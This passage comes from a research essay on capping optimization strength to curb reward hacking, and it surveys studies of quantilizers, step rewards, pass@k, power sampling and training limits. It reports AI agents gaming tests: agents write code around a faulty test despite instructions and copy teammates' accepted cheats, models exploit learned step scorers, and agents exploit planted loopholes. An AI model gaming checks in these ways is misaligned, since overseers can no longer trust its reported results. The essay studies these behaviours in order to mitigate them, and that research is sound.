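Quantilizers do better on this point. If the base distribution seldom builds a maximizer, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent builds one at most 100 times as often as the base distribution does. Arbital describes this as the main advance of the idea. But the protection depends on the base distribution. Experienced programmers often write routing software that calls a standard optimizer, so a model that imitates them will too. The search may have compared only ten programs, but the program it returns may compare millions of routes every morning, using the same flawed measure of cost.

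Arbital's remedy is to count the strength of any optimizer the system builds toward the system's own strength. An optimizer with a limited strength θ could then build another of strength θ, but not a stronger one. Arbital does not give a way to measure this.

### When one call changes the next

Another problem is that copies of a model read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions told them not to write code around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model.

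Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. No one had retrained the model or changed the rule against cheating. A search that always preferred cheats would have to choose from about 69 answers to raise the cheating rate from 4 to 94 percent.

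Agents often cheated even when earlier cheats had been caught. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, nearly always after seeing it labeled as rejected. This was probably because the record also showed them a method that worked. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After the system had accepted one, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning.

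When the same conversation continued to a second problem, 70 percent of agents cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the rate with an empty record. An overseer can therefore remove much of the influence by starting each call in a clean context, but then its assistants can't easily build on one another's discoveries, as AlphaEvolve does by showing the model its best earlier programs.

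Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also did not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But a model's failure rate in a team may be many times higher than the rate an overseer measures on isolated questions.

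### What a budget on the whole would have to count

Limiting each search is not enough, so the overseer also needs a budget for all of them together. It must measure selection relative to the original base distribution, not the latest model, and add up the risks over calls. The budget must include any optimizer that a search builds and any search that the assistants carry out together. The overseer must also measure the base distribution's failure rate in the calls' actual contexts, including the work of other copies.

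Part of this is easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every text. The overseer can compute how much more likely the final model is than the original to write a given program, and reject the program if the ratio is above 100. But long programs can exceed this limit through many small changes. If a program has 1,000 words and symbols, and training has made each of them 1 percent more likely, the whole program is about 21,000 times more likely. Most of that increase may come from changes in style. The overseer could instead limit changes in the features that matter, such as how the program handles customers' addresses, but only those it has thought of.

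The budget would also limit what repetition can achieve. Ten rounds of best-of-100 are useful because they apply far more selection than would be practical in one step. If the overseer allows a total factor of 100, one round uses all of it, so no more rounds are allowed. Christiano's guess about safe and unsafe numbers of inputs suggests a looser budget, if the candidates that an overseer grades count as inputs that might fool it. Four rounds would reach 10⁸, which he thought was probably safe, and ten would reach 10²⁰, where he was unsure. Experiments would be needed to show how much ability a model loses under such limits.

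Improvement through reasoning that the overseer follows, which was the original purpose of amplification, need not count toward the total. The same is true of improvement from a search against a score as sound as a proof checker's or Go's. AlphaZero could repeat its small searches any number of times, because each round of selection made it better at what its designers wanted.

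## Measured performance of limited and unrestricted reinforcement learning

To measure how much more ability a model would have gained without a limit, researchers have to train the same model with and without the limit, using the same amount of computation, and score both versions on the true goal. They can't use the training score for this comparison, because a limit that stops reward hacking will lower it.

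Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dispatcher model's van programs deliver 80 percent of parcels on time before further training. Unrestricted training against a flawed simulator raises this to 97 percent in the simulator but lowers it to 70 percent on real streets. Limited training raises it to 90 percent in the simulator and 86 percent on the streets. The limit therefore lowers the simulator result by 7 points but improves the street result by 16. Measuring how much improvement the limit prevents requires another run, with no limit and with a score based on actual deliveries. If that run reaches 90 percent, limited training has achieved 6 of the 10 points that training could have gained. Researchers call such a run an oracle. They can usually build one only for toy tasks, since anyone who could write down the true goal of a real task would have trained on it from the start.

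It is also hard to compare methods at equal computation. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation once, during training, while best-of-100 multiplies the computation for every question by a hundred. Many comparisons instead equalize the number of attempts, although an attempt can take much more computation with one method than with another.

The closest experiments each test only part of the amplified overseer's situation. Some reward individual steps instead of results, some compare a trained model with the model it started from, and a few vary how strict a limit is. None of them puts an amplified overseer in charge of a delegated search, so how much performance the full arrangement loses has to be inferred from these partial tests.

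### Rewards for steps and rewards for results

Process supervision trains a model on judgments of its individual steps. MONA is a strict version, because each judgment trains only the step it concerns. Most work on mathematics combines the step judgments into one reward for the whole solution, so an early step is still rewarded for what follows. Those experiments measure how much the extra judgments help, but give little evidence of how much a short horizon reduces performance.

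Step rewards can change which behavior is best. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step rewards for language-model agents are harmless exactly when every action they rank highest also leads to the best final result. If they rank a worse action highest, training will teach that action, and if they rank it equal to the best one, training may teach either. Designers who can see the final result can avoid this with potential-based shaping. At each step, they give the agent a reward equal to the change in a fixed estimate of its prospects. These rewards cancel out over the whole task, so the best actions stay the same.

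In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding final answers with rewarding reasoning steps on grade-school math word problems. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed much less labeling. But the models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, and fixing that required feedback on the steps or a learned score that imitated such feedback. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning to 3.4 percent, from 14 percent in earlier work.

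*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) compared two ways of scoring solutions to competition problems. The researchers trained one scorer on about 800,000 human judgments of single steps and another on final answers. For each problem, they sampled up to 1,860 solutions from a fixed model and kept the one with the highest score. The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, and the other scorer did so for 72.4 percent. The researchers did not train the model that wrote the solutions against either scorer, so these results measure best-of-n with two different objectives.

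DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and in 2025 it explained why it had gone back to rewarding final answers. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is right without either unreliable automatic labels or a lot of human work. They also expected a model trained against a step scorer to learn to exploit it, so they would have to keep retraining the scorer. They thought such scorers were good for choosing among finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

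They gave up on AlphaZero-style tree search for related reasons. A text has far more possible continuations at each point than a game of Go has moves, and the search depends on a model that estimates how promising an unfinished answer is, which they found difficult to train. The account lists failed attempts without scores, so it shows what a leading laboratory found practical in 2025 but doesn't measure how much using step-level rewards reduces performance.

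The quantitative comparisons from 2026 have conflicting results. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on the same kind of word problems that Uesato and colleagues used, and changed only the reward between versions. One reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a worked solution, with a penalty for excessive length. Another was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The rest were mixtures of the two.

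| Reward | Correct final answers, percent |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7 |
| 90 percent steps, 10 percent result | 61.1 |
| Half and half | 57.4 |
| Result only | 53.8 |
| 10 percent steps, 90 percent result | 49.3 |

Step rewards scored 10 points higher on the true goal but did not improve the reasoning, although the paper's abstract suggests they did. On a sample of 45 questions, the model trained on steps alone gave a logically sound solution to about 10, the model trained on results to 18, and the model trained on the 90 percent mixture to 27. The steps-only model padded its solutions and contradicted itself. The experiment also gave the step reward a big advantage, since the grader had a complete worked solution to compare with, and an overseer who already has one does not need to delegate a search.

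In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use a learned scorer to judge the steps, which is closer to the overseer's usual position. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested them on six problem sets. The table gives the average over the six.

| Reward during training | 1.5-billion model, percent correct | 7-billion model, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
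| Final answer only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Learned step scores only | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Final answer, with step scores as a fallback | 27.8 | 43.6 |

When the step scores were the whole reward, the small model lost more than half its accuracy, falling from 71 to 31 percent on one set of word problems. The larger model lost about a percentage point. On a selection of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly during training while the number of correct answers barely moved. The models had learned a tidy, numbered style that the scorer rated highly, and their solutions scored poorly when a different step scorer graded them. Process supervision caused the reward hacking that DeepSeek expected.

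The last row shows Agrawal and colleagues' own method, which addresses a weakness in GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred and writes eight answers will get all eight wrong 92 percent of the time. In one difficult training set, the 7-billion-parameter model produced no correct answer to 79 percent of the problems. The method uses the step scores only for groups with no correct answer and relies on the final answer for the rest. Its gains of 3 and 1.6 points are smaller than the 20 and 12 percent in the abstract, which are averages of relative improvements and depend heavily on a few small test sets.

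*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) also reports that agents that analyze data over several steps did better when trained on step scores as well as results than when trained on results alone. With step scores, they reached 78.7 percent accuracy on one benchmark and 64.8 percent on another. The agents trained on results alone soon stopped trying varied approaches and stopped improving.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same trade-off. Step rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to hack if the designers get them wrong. For the overseer, it seems to matter most who judges the steps and whether the final answer still counts. Judgments based on worked solutions helped, while those from a learned scorer helped when developers used them alongside the final answer and hurt when they replaced it. An amplified overseer is meant to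 be a much better judge than either, but these results don't test that.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

The performance lost by limiting optimization strength depends on how much of what reinforcement learning teaches was already in the base distribution. For language models, the base distribution is the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. Researchers compare it with the trained model using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

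*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did much better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, a base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

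The effect grew with training. The next table follows one 7-billion model on competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1, percent | Pass@256, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the early steps, with almost no loss of range. The later steps added 3 points of accuracy but lost more than 4 points of range.

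Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning. Their figures are a little less clear-cut. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, the base model reached 96.2 percent at 256 attempts, and models trained with each of six algorithms scored slightly higher. On the harder set, three of the six matched or beat the base model. These results suggest no clear difference between the base and trained models, rather than an advantage for the base model. The evidence that the base model would write the trained model's solutions is also thin, since it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems.

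Models can also reach correct answers by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of 25 very hard word problems that the base model had answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. So guessing explains some, but not most, of the range of problems the base model solved.

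They suggest that language models differ from Go programs because of their starting points. A Go program chooses among a few hundred moves at a time and can learn even from random games, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments at every point, and random text never solves a problem. Training works only because the pretrained model already writes sensible solutions, and anything far from those is usually nonsense that earns no reward. If this is right, a limit that keeps the search near the pretrained model rules out little that the search would otherwise have achieved.

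### Replies to the study

Xumeng Wen and colleagues disputed the measure in 2025. They proposed counting a problem as solved only if one of the k attempts has both a correct answer and valid reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning by that standard. Mingjie Liu and colleagues disputed the training instead, reporting in *ProRL*, also in 2025, that much longer and carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

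Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept the finding for standard training and attribute it to groups of attempts that all fail. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so training cannot extend its ability beyond problems it already solves occasionally. Their remedy has three rounds. In each, they sample 256 attempts per problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability, show the model a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

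Across five models and three benchmarks, standard training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, and the curriculum raised it by 9.8. The curriculum made 226 of the 538 cases solvable in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models trained with the curriculum no longer solved about 38 cases that the base models had solved.

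This result is hard to interpret because Cai and colleagues do not separate the effect of the reinforcement learning from the effect of imitating a stronger model's solutions, which Yue and colleagues had already found extends a model's range. An overseer at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate. The effects of standard training also varied more than the average suggests. It raised one model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent and lowered another's on MATH-500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. Reinforcement learning alone sometimes extends a model's range considerably, but nobody seems able to predict when it will.

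### Getting the gains by sampling

If the base model can already produce the solutions, better sampling may find them without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a power of 4 raises the probability of the most likely answer to about 0.87. The method doesn't require a reward or a way to check answers. They reported that on a single attempt it did as well as a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

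The power distribution is impossible to sample exactly, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and tending to keep the more likely version. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes an approximation that extends many answers in parallel and is 7 to 40 times as fast. It reports matching or beating the original method in 13 of 16 tests.

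Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that either method samples from the power distribution. In one run of the quicker method, all 64 final candidates descended from only six beginnings. A much simpler procedure, which periodically keeps and copies the four most likely of 16 partial answers, reached 70.0 percent on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter base model, compared with 70.6 percent for the quicker power sampler. Ordinary sampling scored 39.0 percent, and simply making each next word less random scored 63.1 percent, so most of the improvement did not come from power sampling.

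They then trained a model to match the power distribution more faithfully. With the base model, training collapsed into answers that were far too short. Every extra word lowers a text's probability, so the easiest way to raise it is to write less. A strong enough search will therefore exploit a model's own likelihood estimates, as it would any other score. The approximate samplers avoided this problem because they were too weak to find the flaw.

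Unlike Talwar and colleagues, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models trained by reinforcement learning to compare with. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they gave every method the same maximum answer length. On MATH-500, Karan and Du's sampler recovered between 18 and 27 percent of what reinforcement learning had added to three different models. On the harder AIME problems, the sampler did no better overall than always choosing the most likely next word, and 22 percent of its responses ended without a final answer, against 12 percent for ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues had already made their ordinary sampling less random, as is usual, which may be one reason the sampler seemed to add less than in earlier work.

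They next tested which of the trained model's choices matter by running a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models had the same most likely next word, the system sampled from the base model as usual. Where they differed, it used the trained model's most likely word. The two models differed at about 4 percent of positions, but using the trained model's word there raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for the trained model itself.

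The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35 percent of the gain from training. Other imitations failed. For example, the trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that made the base model write "Wait" at similar points cut its accuracy by more than half. The training seems to have taught the model when to stop and check, which a fixed rule does not capture.

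| Method (4-billion model, 120 AIME problems) | Pass@1, percent | Pass@16, percent | Pass@256, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Base model with 4 percent borrowed choices | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

These figures come from a larger run, so they differ slightly from those above. The trained model's lead vanished at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture kept nearly all the accuracy and exceeded the trained model's range by 6 points, though its lead over the base model could still be chance. It also runs two models at once. The trusted model writes 96 percent of the text, but the other 4 percent comes from a model trained without limits and could include any hack that model has learned.

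### How far from the base the gains lie

We can estimate from these results how much optimization the gains need. The base model in the table solves 20.8 percent of the problems at least once in four attempts, slightly more than the trained model solves in one. Best-of-4 with a perfect check on the answers therefore matches the trained model. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence from the base model of at most 0.64 nats and makes no output more than four times as likely. This is a very mild search by the standards of weak optimization, and the overseer could calculate its risk in advance.

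Borrowing tokens from the trained model produces the same gain, but with a very large KL divergence from the base model. Wherever the system overrules the base model, the base model ranks another token higher, so it gives the borrowed token a probability of at most one half. Forcing that token adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 249 came from the trained model. The total divergence is therefore at least 172 nats, the same as best-of-n with an n of 75 or 76 digits.

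Most of this distance does nothing useful. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the replacements in 38 successful responses, three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and 12 percent concerned the formatting of formulas. Limiting the KL divergence of whole responses to 3.6 nats, the value for best-of-100, would rule out this system because of its style. A limit on how much likelier the final answers could become would hardly constrain it, because correct answers became only about twice as likely on average.

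A KL penalty during training discourages a model from moving away from its base model, but it can still fail to preserve the base model's range. When Yue and colleagues added a light KL penalty to their standard setup, the model was about as accurate on a single attempt as without the penalty, but much less accurate at 128 attempts. This fits the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues that this training objective itself reduces variety.

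The comparison with best-of-4 also depends on the perfect check. A trained model needs its answers checked only during training, while best-of-4 needs the check on every question. This is no obstacle for a proof or a program with good tests. For the van programs, an imperfect simulator has to pick among the four answers, so the overoptimization curves apply again.

The results also do not show that weak optimization would be enough for the most valuable searches. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and answered school and competition problems in a single response. The systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026 are far stronger, and their makers have not reported how often the corresponding base models would find such proofs. Even in the small models, pass@k was still rising steeply, from 52.5 percent at 128 attempts to 61.6 percent at 256 for the 4-billion-parameter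 base model. These experiments would not detect solutions that appear once in a million attempts, which are the ones that a tight limit on optimization would miss.

### Tightening a limit on training

Except where it used learned step scores, the training described so far mostly rewarded correct final answers, which are hard to fake. Two 2026 studies deliberately used scores that a model could exploit and compared limits of different strengths.

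Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used four small grid worlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In the first, the agent should push a box upward but can collect a false bonus by standing on a particular square and pushing the box down. In the second, it can take a shortcut through a forbidden square, and it loses points for this only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. In the third, it should water tomatoes but can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. In the fourth, it should collect diamonds, but a switch makes worthless rocks earn ten points each.

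Laidlaw and colleagues' method subtracts λ·D from the score, where D is the distance from a safe reference policy and λ sets how strict the limit is. A good λ must be small enough that the best honest policy still outscores the safe one, and large enough that the honest policy outscores the hack.

Such a λ may not exist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safe policy scores 4, the best honest policy scores 6 at a distance of 2, and the hack scores 20 at a distance of 5. The honest policy beats the safe one only if 6 − 2λ is greater than 4, so λ must be below 1. It beats the hack only if 6 − 2λ is greater than 20 − 5λ, so λ must be above about 4.7. Any penalty large enough to stop the hack therefore also stops the improvement. If the hack is as close to the safe policy as the honest improvement is, no penalty on distance can favor the honest one.

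Opryshko and colleagues checked how often a workable λ exists. For each grid world, they trained a safe policy, an honest policy that saw the true reward, and a hacking policy, ten times each. They measured distance in two ways. Because distance is hard to define between deterministic policies, they also made the policies slightly random, again in two ways. The table shows the percentage of runs in which some λ ranked the honest policy first.

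| Randomness and distance | Box | Supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions weighted by value, chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions weighted by value, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 percent random actions, chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 percent random actions, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A workable λ existed in 42 of 160 cases, and never in the world with rocks and diamonds. These figures may overstate how well the method works, since one λ need not work for all ten runs, and a designer would have to find it without seeing the true reward. However, the test only ranks three finished policies. Nobody trained an agent with the penalty, and such an agent might have settled on a fourth policy that is partly improved and does not hack.

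Their alternative limits what the agent may learn from, but not how far it may move. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both using the agent's current value estimate, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores worse. Learning from the false bonus would lead the agent to push the box down, which its current estimate still rates as bad, so the method discards that experience.

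In the four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well on the true goal as an oracle, while agents trained the ordinary way learned to hack the reward. In the robot tasks, a safe policy that stopped learning did much worse. The method made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Christiano would not be satisfied with a slowdown of that size unless it shrank as systems grew.

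The method also needs some early experience free of hacking, to give the agent a sensible initial estimate. In the grid worlds, the researchers got this from versions with the hack removed. With the tomatoes, it worked only when they gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket could not distort. If the initial estimate already rates an exploit highly, the method will allow it. An amplified overseer could perhaps supply the estimate, and the guarantee would then depend on how accurate its judgments are. If they are always within ε of the truth, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy at most 2ε worse than its twin.

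### A limit on the direction of training

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the directions in which training may change a language model's weights. They noticed that the main direction of change stays nearly the same throughout training when a model learns without hacking, but shifts when it begins to hack. They therefore first train the model briefly on clean worked examples and record the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. The limit is tight with one permitted direction and looser with ten.

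One test of limited and unrestricted reinforcement learning used a 3-billion-parameter model and about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The true reward is the model's score on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
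| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One permitted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five permitted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten permitted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model found the loophole within about 50 steps, and by the end it could no longer solve problems honestly. With five or ten directions, it started using the loophole at about step 200. With one direction, it had not used the loophole after 400 steps.

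As expected, the tightest limit held back learning, but its peak was only 0.02 below that of the loosest. Every limited run peaked above the unlimited one. All the runs, including the unlimited one, already had a light KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse. Runs using two other techniques, which smooth training without limiting its direction, also ended at zero.

A gap of 0.02 on one run of one small model could be chance, and the researchers call the study preliminary. The limited models also had the benefit of clean examples. More importantly, the researchers report no score for the same reinforcement learning without a loophole, which would be the oracle here. The results show only that limited reinforcement learning does better than reinforcement learning that collapses. It is still unknown how much an honest search could have taught the model in directions the clean examples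 did not point to, and an overseer who delegates a search hopes to gain skills of that kind.

### The measurements side by side

The next table lists these results with those of the earlier experiments on each limit. The tasks and baselines differ between rows, so the sizes of the losses are not comparable.

| Limit | Task | Capability lost | Hacking avoided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: an exact scorer | Moving a sofa around a corner in three dimensions | Certified volume of 1.81 out of an estimated 1.84 | Exploiting errors in geometry software | Georgiev and colleagues |
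| Horizon: one step, reliable approval | Loan decisions | None beyond what came from cheating | A hidden code for nationality | Farquhar and colleagues |
| Horizon: one step, learned approval | Camera and boxes | Intended behavior in 11.9 percent of cases, against 99.9 with exact approval | All of it, but the agent did little | Heath |
| Step rewards from worked solutions | Word problems, 0.5-billion model | None; 10 points gained | Not measured | Palandye and colleagues |
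| Step rewards from a learned scorer alone | Six sets of mathematics problems | 14.8 points for the small model, 1 for the larger | None; the models hacked the scorer | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Strength: quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Three video games with flawed scores | None against ordinary reinforcement learning; in two games, slightly worse than imitation | Gaming of the score in all three | Carey |
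| Strength: sampling likely answers, no training | MATH-500 and AIME | 73 to 82 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, all of it on AIME | No reward to hack | Zhang and colleagues |
| Strength: best of 4 with a perfect check | AIME, 4-billion model | None against one attempt by the trained model | No output more than 4 times as likely | Zhang and colleagues |
| Strength: light KL penalty in training | Mathematics, 7-billion model | None on one attempt, a lot at 128 attempts | Not measured | Yue and colleagues |
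| Strength: penalty for leaving a safe policy | Four grid worlds | In 118 of 160 cases, no penalty put the honest policy first | Only with a penalty that often ruled out the improvement too | Opryshko and colleagues |
| Vetting what the agent learns from | Four grid worlds, three simulated robots | Little against an oracle; robot training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long | The hacks in all seven tasks | Opryshko and colleagues |
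| One permitted direction of training | Mathematics with a loophole, 3-billion model | 0.02 in peak true reward against ten directions | The loophole, for at least 400 steps instead of about 50 | Deng and colleagues |
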